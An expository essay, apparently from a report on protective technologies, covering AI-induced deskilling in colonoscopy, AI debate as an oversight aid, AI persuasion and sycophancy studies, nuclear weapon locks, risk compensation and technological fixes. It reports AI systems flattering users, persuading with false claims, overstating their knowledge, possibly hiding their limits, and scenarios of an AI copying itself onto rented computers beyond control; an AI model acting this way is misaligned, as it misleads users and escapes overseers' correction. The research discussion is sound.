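People who work with a tool every day may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. The centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and continued to do some examinations without it.

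The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk found the result surprising and suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

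Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI or without it, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season and the mix of patients. The patients did differ, but one difference makes the fall in detection harder to explain, because more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. More seriously, Zhou points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

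A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Given the margin of error, the odds of finding one could still have fallen by up to 24%. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. The two studies measured slightly different things, but a modest loss of skill would be consistent with both results. So would other explanations of the Polish result.

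The tool could still be worth using even if the loss of skill is real. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, and the loss of skill lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, doctors will find more adenomas overall as long as AI is on for more than about 43% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the 8 points may be too high, if some doctors in the comparison groups had already lost skill. The calculation looks worse for emergencies, because a power cut or a cyberattack could switch off a warning system just when its operators need it, and they would have had no recent practice without it.

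### Two advisers who disagree

Someone who can't tell whether an AI adviser is right could ask two such advisers to argue opposite sides. AI safety researchers are interested in such debates because people may have to judge answers from systems that know more than they do. The researchers hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one against an opponent.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this with 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged a claim true or false, took part in three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and then judged the claim again. In the debates, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite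 sides. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, so it argued for the correct side about half the time.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics it was 5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges also had a better sense of how confident to be after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). The debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time.

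However, an adviser that is right only half the time is easy for debate to beat. In the study, judges ended with the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates held for better advisers, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would have beaten debate. Debate is therefore most useful when people have no idea how reliable an adviser is, or suspect it of taking a side. Debate can guard against misleading advice, which had a large effect in the study: about half of the judges who began with the right answer changed their minds when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

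Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI systems as judges, so this part of the study doesn't show that debate helps people judge such claims. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds reached 78.5%, well above the human judges. But an AI judge may make the same mistakes as the debaters, so the higher score isn't enough reason for an organisation to do without people altogether.

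### Persuasion and flattery

Most people who talk to an AI system hear only one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive such a system can be. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Some of the human partners were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

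The AI also beat professional fundraisers when real money was involved. After a conversation, volunteers could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised an average of about 7p more per volunteer than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised about 21p more.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and the share of false claims listeners heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

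Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The volunteers had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, which few voters would do, but somebody who consults an AI adviser every day has such conversations routinely.

Debate may help even if false claims persuade as well as true ones, because a second adviser can point out the first one's errors. Rahman's judges had a second adviser, while Hackenburg's listeners had to find the errors alone. No experiment has yet directly tested whether this explains the difference in results, but it suggests that a persuasive adviser is welcome only if the adviser is right and honest, or if someone equally able is arguing back.

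An adviser can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to flatter their users and endorse what they already think. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people talked to an AI system about a conflict with another person. Those who talked to a flattering version of the system were less willing to repair the conflict afterwards. This may be partly because that version mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

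The participants nevertheless trusted the flattering system more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. A company that trains its product on users' ratings, or competes to keep users coming back, therefore has a reason to make the product flatter them. The people who most need to hear an objection, such as an engineer who is sure that a dam will hold, may be the ones who switch to an adviser that doesn't raise any.

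### Advisers that know their limits

Forethought has sketched five personal AI tools, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder", meant to narrow the gap between how well people could decide and how well they do. A "guardian angel" would run in the background and warn its user just before they did something they might regret. An automated briefing would collect the facts for an upcoming decision. "Reflection scaffolding" would ask questions, as a coach does, to help someone think through a difficult situation. Recommendation systems would aim for what users will still approve of much later, instead of what holds their attention. The fifth tool would offer lessons that fit a person's needs and daily routine.

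Each of these tools would need protection against the problems above. Few of the things a person does in a day are serious mistakes, so unless a guardian angel was very accurate, most of its alarms would be false and its user would learn to ignore them. A briefing can mislead by leaving out facts, as the radiologists who stopped looking at the cancers show. The coach seems the safest because questions give the user less to copy, but a flattering coach would ask only comfortable ones. Aiming for users' long-term approval is better than aiming for clicks, though people may keep approving of flattery for years. Forethought presents these tools as early sketches and reports no trials.

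A more fundamental remedy would be an AI that can recognise when a problem is beyond its abilities. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems lack wisdom, which it defines as the ability to deal with problems that analysis can't solve, such as those where nobody can learn the probabilities or the goals can't be compared. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect, but these often conflict. A heart specialist, for example, needs both "trust your judgement" and "trust those who know more", so she also needs a way to recognise when a junior colleague knows more about a particular patient.

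Johnson and colleagues define *metacognition* as the ability to reflect on one's own thinking and regulate it. It includes knowing what one doesn't know, deferring to others when appropriate, and looking for other points of view. An AI with metacognition would model its own computations and use that model to guide what it does next. AI systems in 2024 did this poorly. They were overconfident, and some claimed access to live information they didn't have. The researchers propose tests of metacognition and training in wise reasoning.

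An invented example shows why this would help. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its user 70%. If the AI can pick out the half of the cases on which it is right 96% of the time, the user can follow it on those and decide the others alone. Together they will be right 83% of the time, better than either. If the AI's confidence means nothing, the same arrangement gives only 75%. (Both figures assume that the user is no worse on the cases the AI finds hard.)

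Johnson and colleagues present wise AI as an alternative to aligning AI with particular human values. That goes too far, because an AI adviser that knows its limits can still hide them to persuade a user. Wisdom is also hard to test on problems with no agreed answer, though researchers can at least measure an AI's calibration on questions that have one.

### Design choices that have helped

Rajpurkar's experiment with radiologists offers some support for relying on AI selectively. The AI's advice was most useful when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice from the AI made the results worse. He proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. The finding about confidence comes from data, but the whole arrangement needs its own trial to show whether it works.

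Dividing the work can also help. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task than when both did all of it. In the earlier review, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, and their average gain (0.22) could have been due to chance. The newer comparison wasn't an experiment, so its result may partly reflect researchers dividing the work mainly in tasks that suit it. But the result fits the bridge calculation, because an inspector who handles only what the computer can't do has fewer chances to reject its good advice.

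The effect of a tool also depends on the user's experience. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised the share of examinations in which inexperienced doctors found a polyp from 31.9% to 39.5%, but experienced doctors did not improve. Beginners were also the easiest to mislead in the study of brain scans, so a hospital that gives them an AI should check how they respond when it is wrong. Learning with AI need not make them dependent on it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later did better on their own, though the study included only six doctors.

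The evidence is mixed on whether explanations from an AI help the people using it. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' society, that showing the probability of each answer, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions could all reduce automation bias. The 2024 review found no significant benefit from showing either explanations or the AI's confidence. In the 2026 update, people gained more when the AI's answers came with explanations. But *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which visual explanations did not stop doctors from following a biased AI. An explanation helps only if the user can spot a bad one, so developers should test their explanations on cases where the AI is wrong.

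## Why protective technologies fail or create new risks

An accurate tool may prevent no harm, even if its user knows exactly when to trust it, because nobody can act on its findings or because the people in charge leave it switched off. A protective technology can also do harm by introducing new faults, by encouraging people to take more risks, or by giving its owners power over everyone else.

### The weakest step

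Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country notices 90% of new dangers, correctly estimates 90% of those it notices, agrees on a response to 90% of those it has estimated, and carries out 30% of the agreed responses. It then deals with about 22% of all dangers (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3). A better risk model that raised the share correctly estimated to 99% would add only two percentage points. Carrying out 60% of the agreed responses would double the total, to 44%. If the country still carried out only 30% of them, even perfect sensors, forecasts and negotiations could not raise the total above 30%.

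Raising any of the four figures by a tenth of its value raises the total by a tenth. The weakest step matters because it is the only one that could double, but it isn't always the best place to spend money. A cheap forecasting tool that adds two percentage points may be better value than rebuilding a health service to add 22.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments' ability to act is the bottleneck in crises involving AI. The team listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as shutting down a model that has copied itself onto rented computers, and rated how much 13 of them would matter in different scenarios. For some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the team rated 12 of the 13 indispensable. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance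 that all of them were ready would be only about 28%. Few capabilities were indispensable in scenarios involving biological weapons. These results are very preliminary, since the team rated so few of the capabilities, and each of those at most twice.

Preparing for the wrong danger doesn't help much either. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't anticipate a virus that spreads widely through people without symptoms, as the COVID-19 virus did. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend capabilities that are useful in many scenarios over those that fit the most likely one.

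### Locks that the Air Force did not want

According to Bellovin (2004), permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, guard against enemy states, terrorists, rogue or coerced American troops, and allies, who were the original concern. The United States had sent nuclear weapons to NATO bases in Europe, where an ally might have seized one. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all of these weapons (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

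The project received the highest national priority the following March, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Progress was slower for Minuteman, the long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off a decision on locks for the missile until they had a feasibility report.

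The military objected to locks on nuclear weapons because a jammed lock or a late code could prevent a launch the president had ordered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and they cared more about readiness.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Air Force installed a lock in the Minuteman control centres but set its code to eight zeros, which every crew knew. The military told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

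Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual says that the code switches will be at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The manual allows for a different setting in wartime, so the claim about the zeros depends partly on the missing step and partly on Blair's memory. But the crews' access to the code matters more than its digits. According to an official history of Strategic Air Command, in 1977 the command needed to remove the code from the control centres to end their "independent launch capability". Until then, the crews had the code beside them, so the lock could not stop them from launching.

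Other barriers remained, since each centre had two officers and the Air Force says a launch also required a command from a second centre. Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who reviewed Blair's information and agreed that Strategic Air Command had generally resisted technical safeguards because they might make the weapons harder to use.

The command replaced the panels in 1977 to save money. It planned to employ fewer crews and put them on duty more often, so it wanted to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons, but the new panels prevented a crew from launching until the code arrived with the order. The lock finally worked, 15 years after Kennedy's order for the European weapons, because it had become useful to the people who had to install it.

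A working lock stops protecting a weapon once someone unlocks it. According to War on the Rocks, crews release the locks on warheads for silo and submarine missiles before mounting the warheads, so the locks protect them only in storage and transit.

Officials may also believe they are protected when they aren't. Blair (2014), reviewing a history of nuclear accidents by the journalist Eric Schlosser, writes that secrecy often left even presidents and defence secretaries unaware of the dangers. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, learned from Blair four decades later that the codes for the missile launch locks had been set to all zeros. An inspector who visited a control centre and asked the crew to show what the lock prevented would have found the problem quickly.

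### Safeguards that cause accidents

In October 1966, a safety feature caused a partial meltdown at Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium. A cone below the core was meant to spread out molten fuel after a meltdown, so that the fuel could not collect and restart the chain reaction. Engineers had covered the cone with zirconium plates as a further precaution. One plate came loose and blocked the flow of sodium, and two fuel assemblies overheated and partly melted. Nobody was hurt, but investigators needed about a year to find the plate.

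In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which discusses the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is *interactive complexity*, where parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A new safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest, so even if it prevents the accidents it was designed for, it can cause others. Perrow concludes that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons because no safeguard could make them safe enough.

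The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He considered these forces a hard case for the theory because they had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found a long series of close calls. Safeguards caused some of them. In the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept a bomber in the air near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it or only a communications line had failed. In January 1968, the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium over the ice. If the bomber had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would in an attack.

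These cases show that safeguards can cause accidents, but not how often, because safeguards that work without incident are rarely written about. The rarer the original accident, the less new risk a safeguard can add before it does more harm than good. Suppose a plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a new safety system prevents 90% of these accidents but has a one in 2,000 chance each year of causing one. The total risk falls from 10 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. If the original chance was only one in 10,000, the same system raises the total to about 5 in 10,000.

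Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and replied that some organisations run complex and dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. On a carrier's deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. People train constantly, several of them check the same thing, and in an emergency the person who knows most takes charge regardless of rank. In one well-known case, a sailor admitted to losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its aircraft to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day the officers publicly commended him.

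Good organisation clearly prevents many accidents that Perrow's theory might lead one to expect. But carrier crews launch and land aircraft thousands of times a year, so they soon learn which habits are dangerous. People who guard against an engineered pandemic or a mistaken nuclear launch get hardly any such practice. Perrow's theory has its own weakness, since it gives no date by which an accident should have happened, and so a plant with a clean record never counts against it.

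Removing a hazard avoids much of this problem. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz advised factories to store less of any dangerous chemical, on the principle that "what you don't have can't leak". When a safe substitute technology exists, this is a good reason to prefer it to another layer of alarms.

### Using up the extra safety

*Risk compensation* means taking more risk because one feels better protected. Strategic Air Command, for example, used its new locks to let officers sleep on duty. The economist Sam Peltzman made the most famous claim about risk compensation in 1975, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. From the late 1960s, the American government required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, steering columns that give way in a crash, and other safety features. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them.

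Peltzman used the trend in road deaths before car safety rules were introduced to predict how many deaths there would have been afterwards without the rules. The actual number was about the same, so he concluded that the rules had saved no lives overall. His data over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians died, as one would expect if drivers had become less careful. His data comparing states did not show this pattern.

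Later research mostly contradicts him. His result depended on predicting what would have happened without the rules, and other researchers got different answers when they changed the calculation slightly. The injury researcher Leon Robertson instead compared cars that were on the road in the same years, some built before the rules and some after. The newer cars had fewer deaths per mile, and pedestrians were no worse off. In 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared seat belt use across American states and found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government claimed. They found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more dangerously.

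But risk compensation does happen. In a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s, taxis with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and had about as many accidents as taxis without them. Drivers can notice better brakes every time they use them, but they notice a stronger steering column only in a crash. This probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

When people partly compensate for a safety device by taking more risks, they reduce its benefit and can shift risk to others. Suppose that 100 people in cars and 20 pedestrians die in a town each year. A device halves a car occupant's chance of dying in a crash, and drivers respond by having 20% more crashes. Total deaths fall from 120 to 84, with deaths in cars falling to 60 but pedestrian deaths rising to 24.

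Governments and companies may respond to a safeguard by taking more extra risk than drivers do, because they plan around it deliberately. A town that builds a levee often allows more houses behind it, so floods become rarer but a flood that overtops the levee destroys more. An AI company that trusts its monitoring system might release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would. Whether that is reasonable depends on how well the monitoring works, so someone outside the company should test it.

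### Protection for a few

Better tools for reaching agreement seem unlikely to help a lone attacker, but they could help a conspiracy. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up such tools, but warn that some could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense.

Tools that help governments reach agreements could also help people plan a coup. A group that wants to seize power has to find willing members, agree on who gets what, and trust that nobody will betray the plan, and these difficulties protect everyone else. An automated negotiator that handles secret offers could help two governments find a compromise, but it could also help fifty officials agree on how to divide power after a coup. A system that makes commitments binding could reduce their fear of betrayal. A public institution could run such tools and publish who uses them and for what purpose, but people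 with bad intentions would look for versions without those rules.

Tools can also increase inequality even when nobody intends harm. In *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007) ask whether new technical abilities in an unequal society tend to benefit the rich and powerful most. They give examples from military and medical research, and look for research that has reduced unjustified inequalities. Vaccines have reduced inequality by saving millions of poor children, but they can also benefit richer people more. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with about three quarters of people in rich countries.

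The philosopher Arne Naess objected that technological remedies tend to protect existing ways of life and the interests that benefit from them, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018). For example, people who can filter the air in their homes have less reason to demand that a factory stop polluting. A protective technology can therefore weaken the political pressure to remove the danger, especially when the most influential people get the technology first.

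### Weinberg's case for technological fixes

Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought engineers could do a great deal about problems that politics had failed to solve. According to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018), Weinberg coined the term *technological fix* in 1965. It means a technical remedy for a problem with social or political causes.

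Weinberg (1966) argues in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems are hard to solve because they arise when many people behave badly, and all of them must be persuaded to change. Solving a technical problem requires far fewer decisions. For instance, a woman has to decide to take the contraceptive pill every day, but only has to decide once to use an intrauterine device. If people won't stop driving drunk, engineers can build cars that let them survive a crash.

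Weinberg (1966) says in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that Kennedy decided almost single-handedly to send people to the moon, and that his decision was enough to start the space programme. Kennedy also ordered locks for nuclear weapons, but that went much less smoothly. NASA wanted to go to the moon, whereas the military did not want the locks. Weinberg's argument works best when the organisation that has to build and use the fix wants it.

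Some of Weinberg's own examples look less convincing now. He expected huge nuclear plants to turn seawater into fresh water on many dry coasts within 10 to 20 years, eventually at a price farmers could afford. The first plant was probably going to be near Los Angeles, but its backers abandoned it in 1968 as costs rose. Desalination has since spread, mostly without nuclear power. Weinberg also called the hydrogen bomb the nearest thing to a quick fix for war, because it made a large war too dangerous to start. No nuclear powers have fought a large war with each other since, but the false alarms and the crash at Thule suggest this was partly luck.

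Weinberg called such remedies "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until something disturbs them, and he accepted that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He concluded that technology would never replace social reform but could make hard problems easier and give people more time. This is a better and much more modest claim than the one his hydrogen bomb example suggests. The extra time is valuable only if people use it, and risk compensation is a reason to doubt that they always will.

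### Three rules for choosing a fix

In 2008 the policy researchers Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging which problems technology can fix. They compared vaccination, which has prevented a great deal of disease, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no clearly better method. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises their argument.

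1. The technology must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine works even in a badly run health system, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
2. People must be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute.
3. Research should improve a standard technology that already works. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with folk knowledge, and scientists have been improving it ever since.

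A measles vaccine meets all three rules. A universal vaccine against viruses that do not exist yet does worse, because researchers have no outbreak to test it in and no working version to improve. The second rule is also less reliable than it seemed in 2008, because agreement about results depends on trust as well as data. Many people rejected the evidence that COVID-19 vaccines prevented deaths, even though it was very strong.

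A warning system does badly on the first rule, because a siren protects people only if they act on it. Engineers can sometimes fix this by connecting the sensor directly to the response. Japan's railways, for example, automatically brake their fast trains when sensors detect an earthquake, and a false alarm only delays the passengers. Connecting a missile warning system to the missiles would also satisfy the first rule, but it would be too dangerous, because false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980 could launch them. On the second rule, people can count false alarms, but they can't count missed attacks if there has never been an attack. Warning systems do better on the third rule, since engineers already have radars, satellites and seismometers to improve.

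An AI adviser depends even more on its user, who may ignore good advice or follow bad advice because of automation bias. Its results are easy to judge when it reads an X-ray or forecasts next month's inflation, but not when it recommends a policy on dangerous research. Language models are a working technology that can be improved, but they change every few months, and nobody has found a standard way of using them that reliably leads to better decisions. An AI adviser on policy therefore looks more like a method of teaching reading than a vaccine. When a technology doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz recommends funding the research as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure, and telling the public so.

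Sandberg concludes from the first rule that protective technologies should ideally act directly on the problem, for example by undoing an otherwise irreversible change. But such technologies are usually narrow, and a society that followed the rules strictly would have little protection against unforeseen dangers. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) propose using the rules to screen technologies as one part of a wider selection process, which leaves room for a few broad and uncertain projects.

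The rules also barely address whether anyone will use the technology. A coded lock would have passed them, because it produces its effect directly, a technician can easily test it, and engineers had made locks for centuries. Yet for years it would not have stopped a Minuteman crew from launching. Anyone applying the rules should also ask who has to install the technology and what they would gain or lose.

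### Whether institutions should come first

If so many failures come from people and organisations, it might be better to improve them directly. Brian Tomasik argues for this in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). *Differential intellectual progress*, a term he takes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, means prioritising knowledge that reduces risk over knowledge that increases it. Tomasik thinks faster technology may do more harm than good on average, while social science is generally beneficial. He would promote philosophical reflection, tolerance and institutions for cooperation so that the world becomes wiser before it becomes more powerful.

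Tomasik imagines that people in the Middle Ages had advanced rapidly to the verge of building a general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved too, but they would have missed centuries of slower learning and would probably have made worse decisions than people today. He cares about how wise people are when they reach a given level of technology. He admits that waiting also has dangers, since the world could become less peaceful in the meantime.

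Tomasik doubts even some judgement aids. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested forecasting tournaments and prediction markets to help institutions respond to AI. Tomasik replies that better forecasting would indirectly speed up technology and could accelerate an arms race if militaries used it. The arms race concern is fair if only one side has the tool. If both sides had it, accurate forecasts might also calm a race that each had joined because it overestimated the other.

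The two views overlap. Convergence Analysis treats differential technology development as one part of differential intellectual progress, which is part of a broader category that includes political change. Sandbrink and colleagues count methods and principles for designing institutions as technology, so a better voting procedure fits both views. Tomasik himself makes an exception for the internet, which made Wikipedia possible, and says that analysing a particular project is far more useful than labelling it technology or social science.

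Protective technology and policy work do compete for money and people. Someone who spends a year building a forecasting tool can't spend that year drafting a treaty. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues offers a little evidence on how to choose between them. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the most scenarios, which supports Tomasik's view. Among the capabilities that could stop the crisis, containing an AI system already in use ranked first, and that requires both technical means and legal authority.

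A group of programmers can build a tool in months, but making a society more tolerant and thoughtful takes decades, and perhaps no one knows how to do it. Tomasik's programme is therefore poorly suited to a danger that may arrive within a few years, though a particular institution, such as an inspectorate, can be ready much sooner.

For many dangers, neither technology nor institutions are enough on their own. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The prospect of substitutes made the cuts acceptable to industry, and the treaty gave companies a reason to develop and sell those substitutes. The locks on Minuteman nuclear missiles show what can happen when the technology exists but the institution doesn't want it. A law requiring independent inspections might have achieved far more there than another year of engineering.
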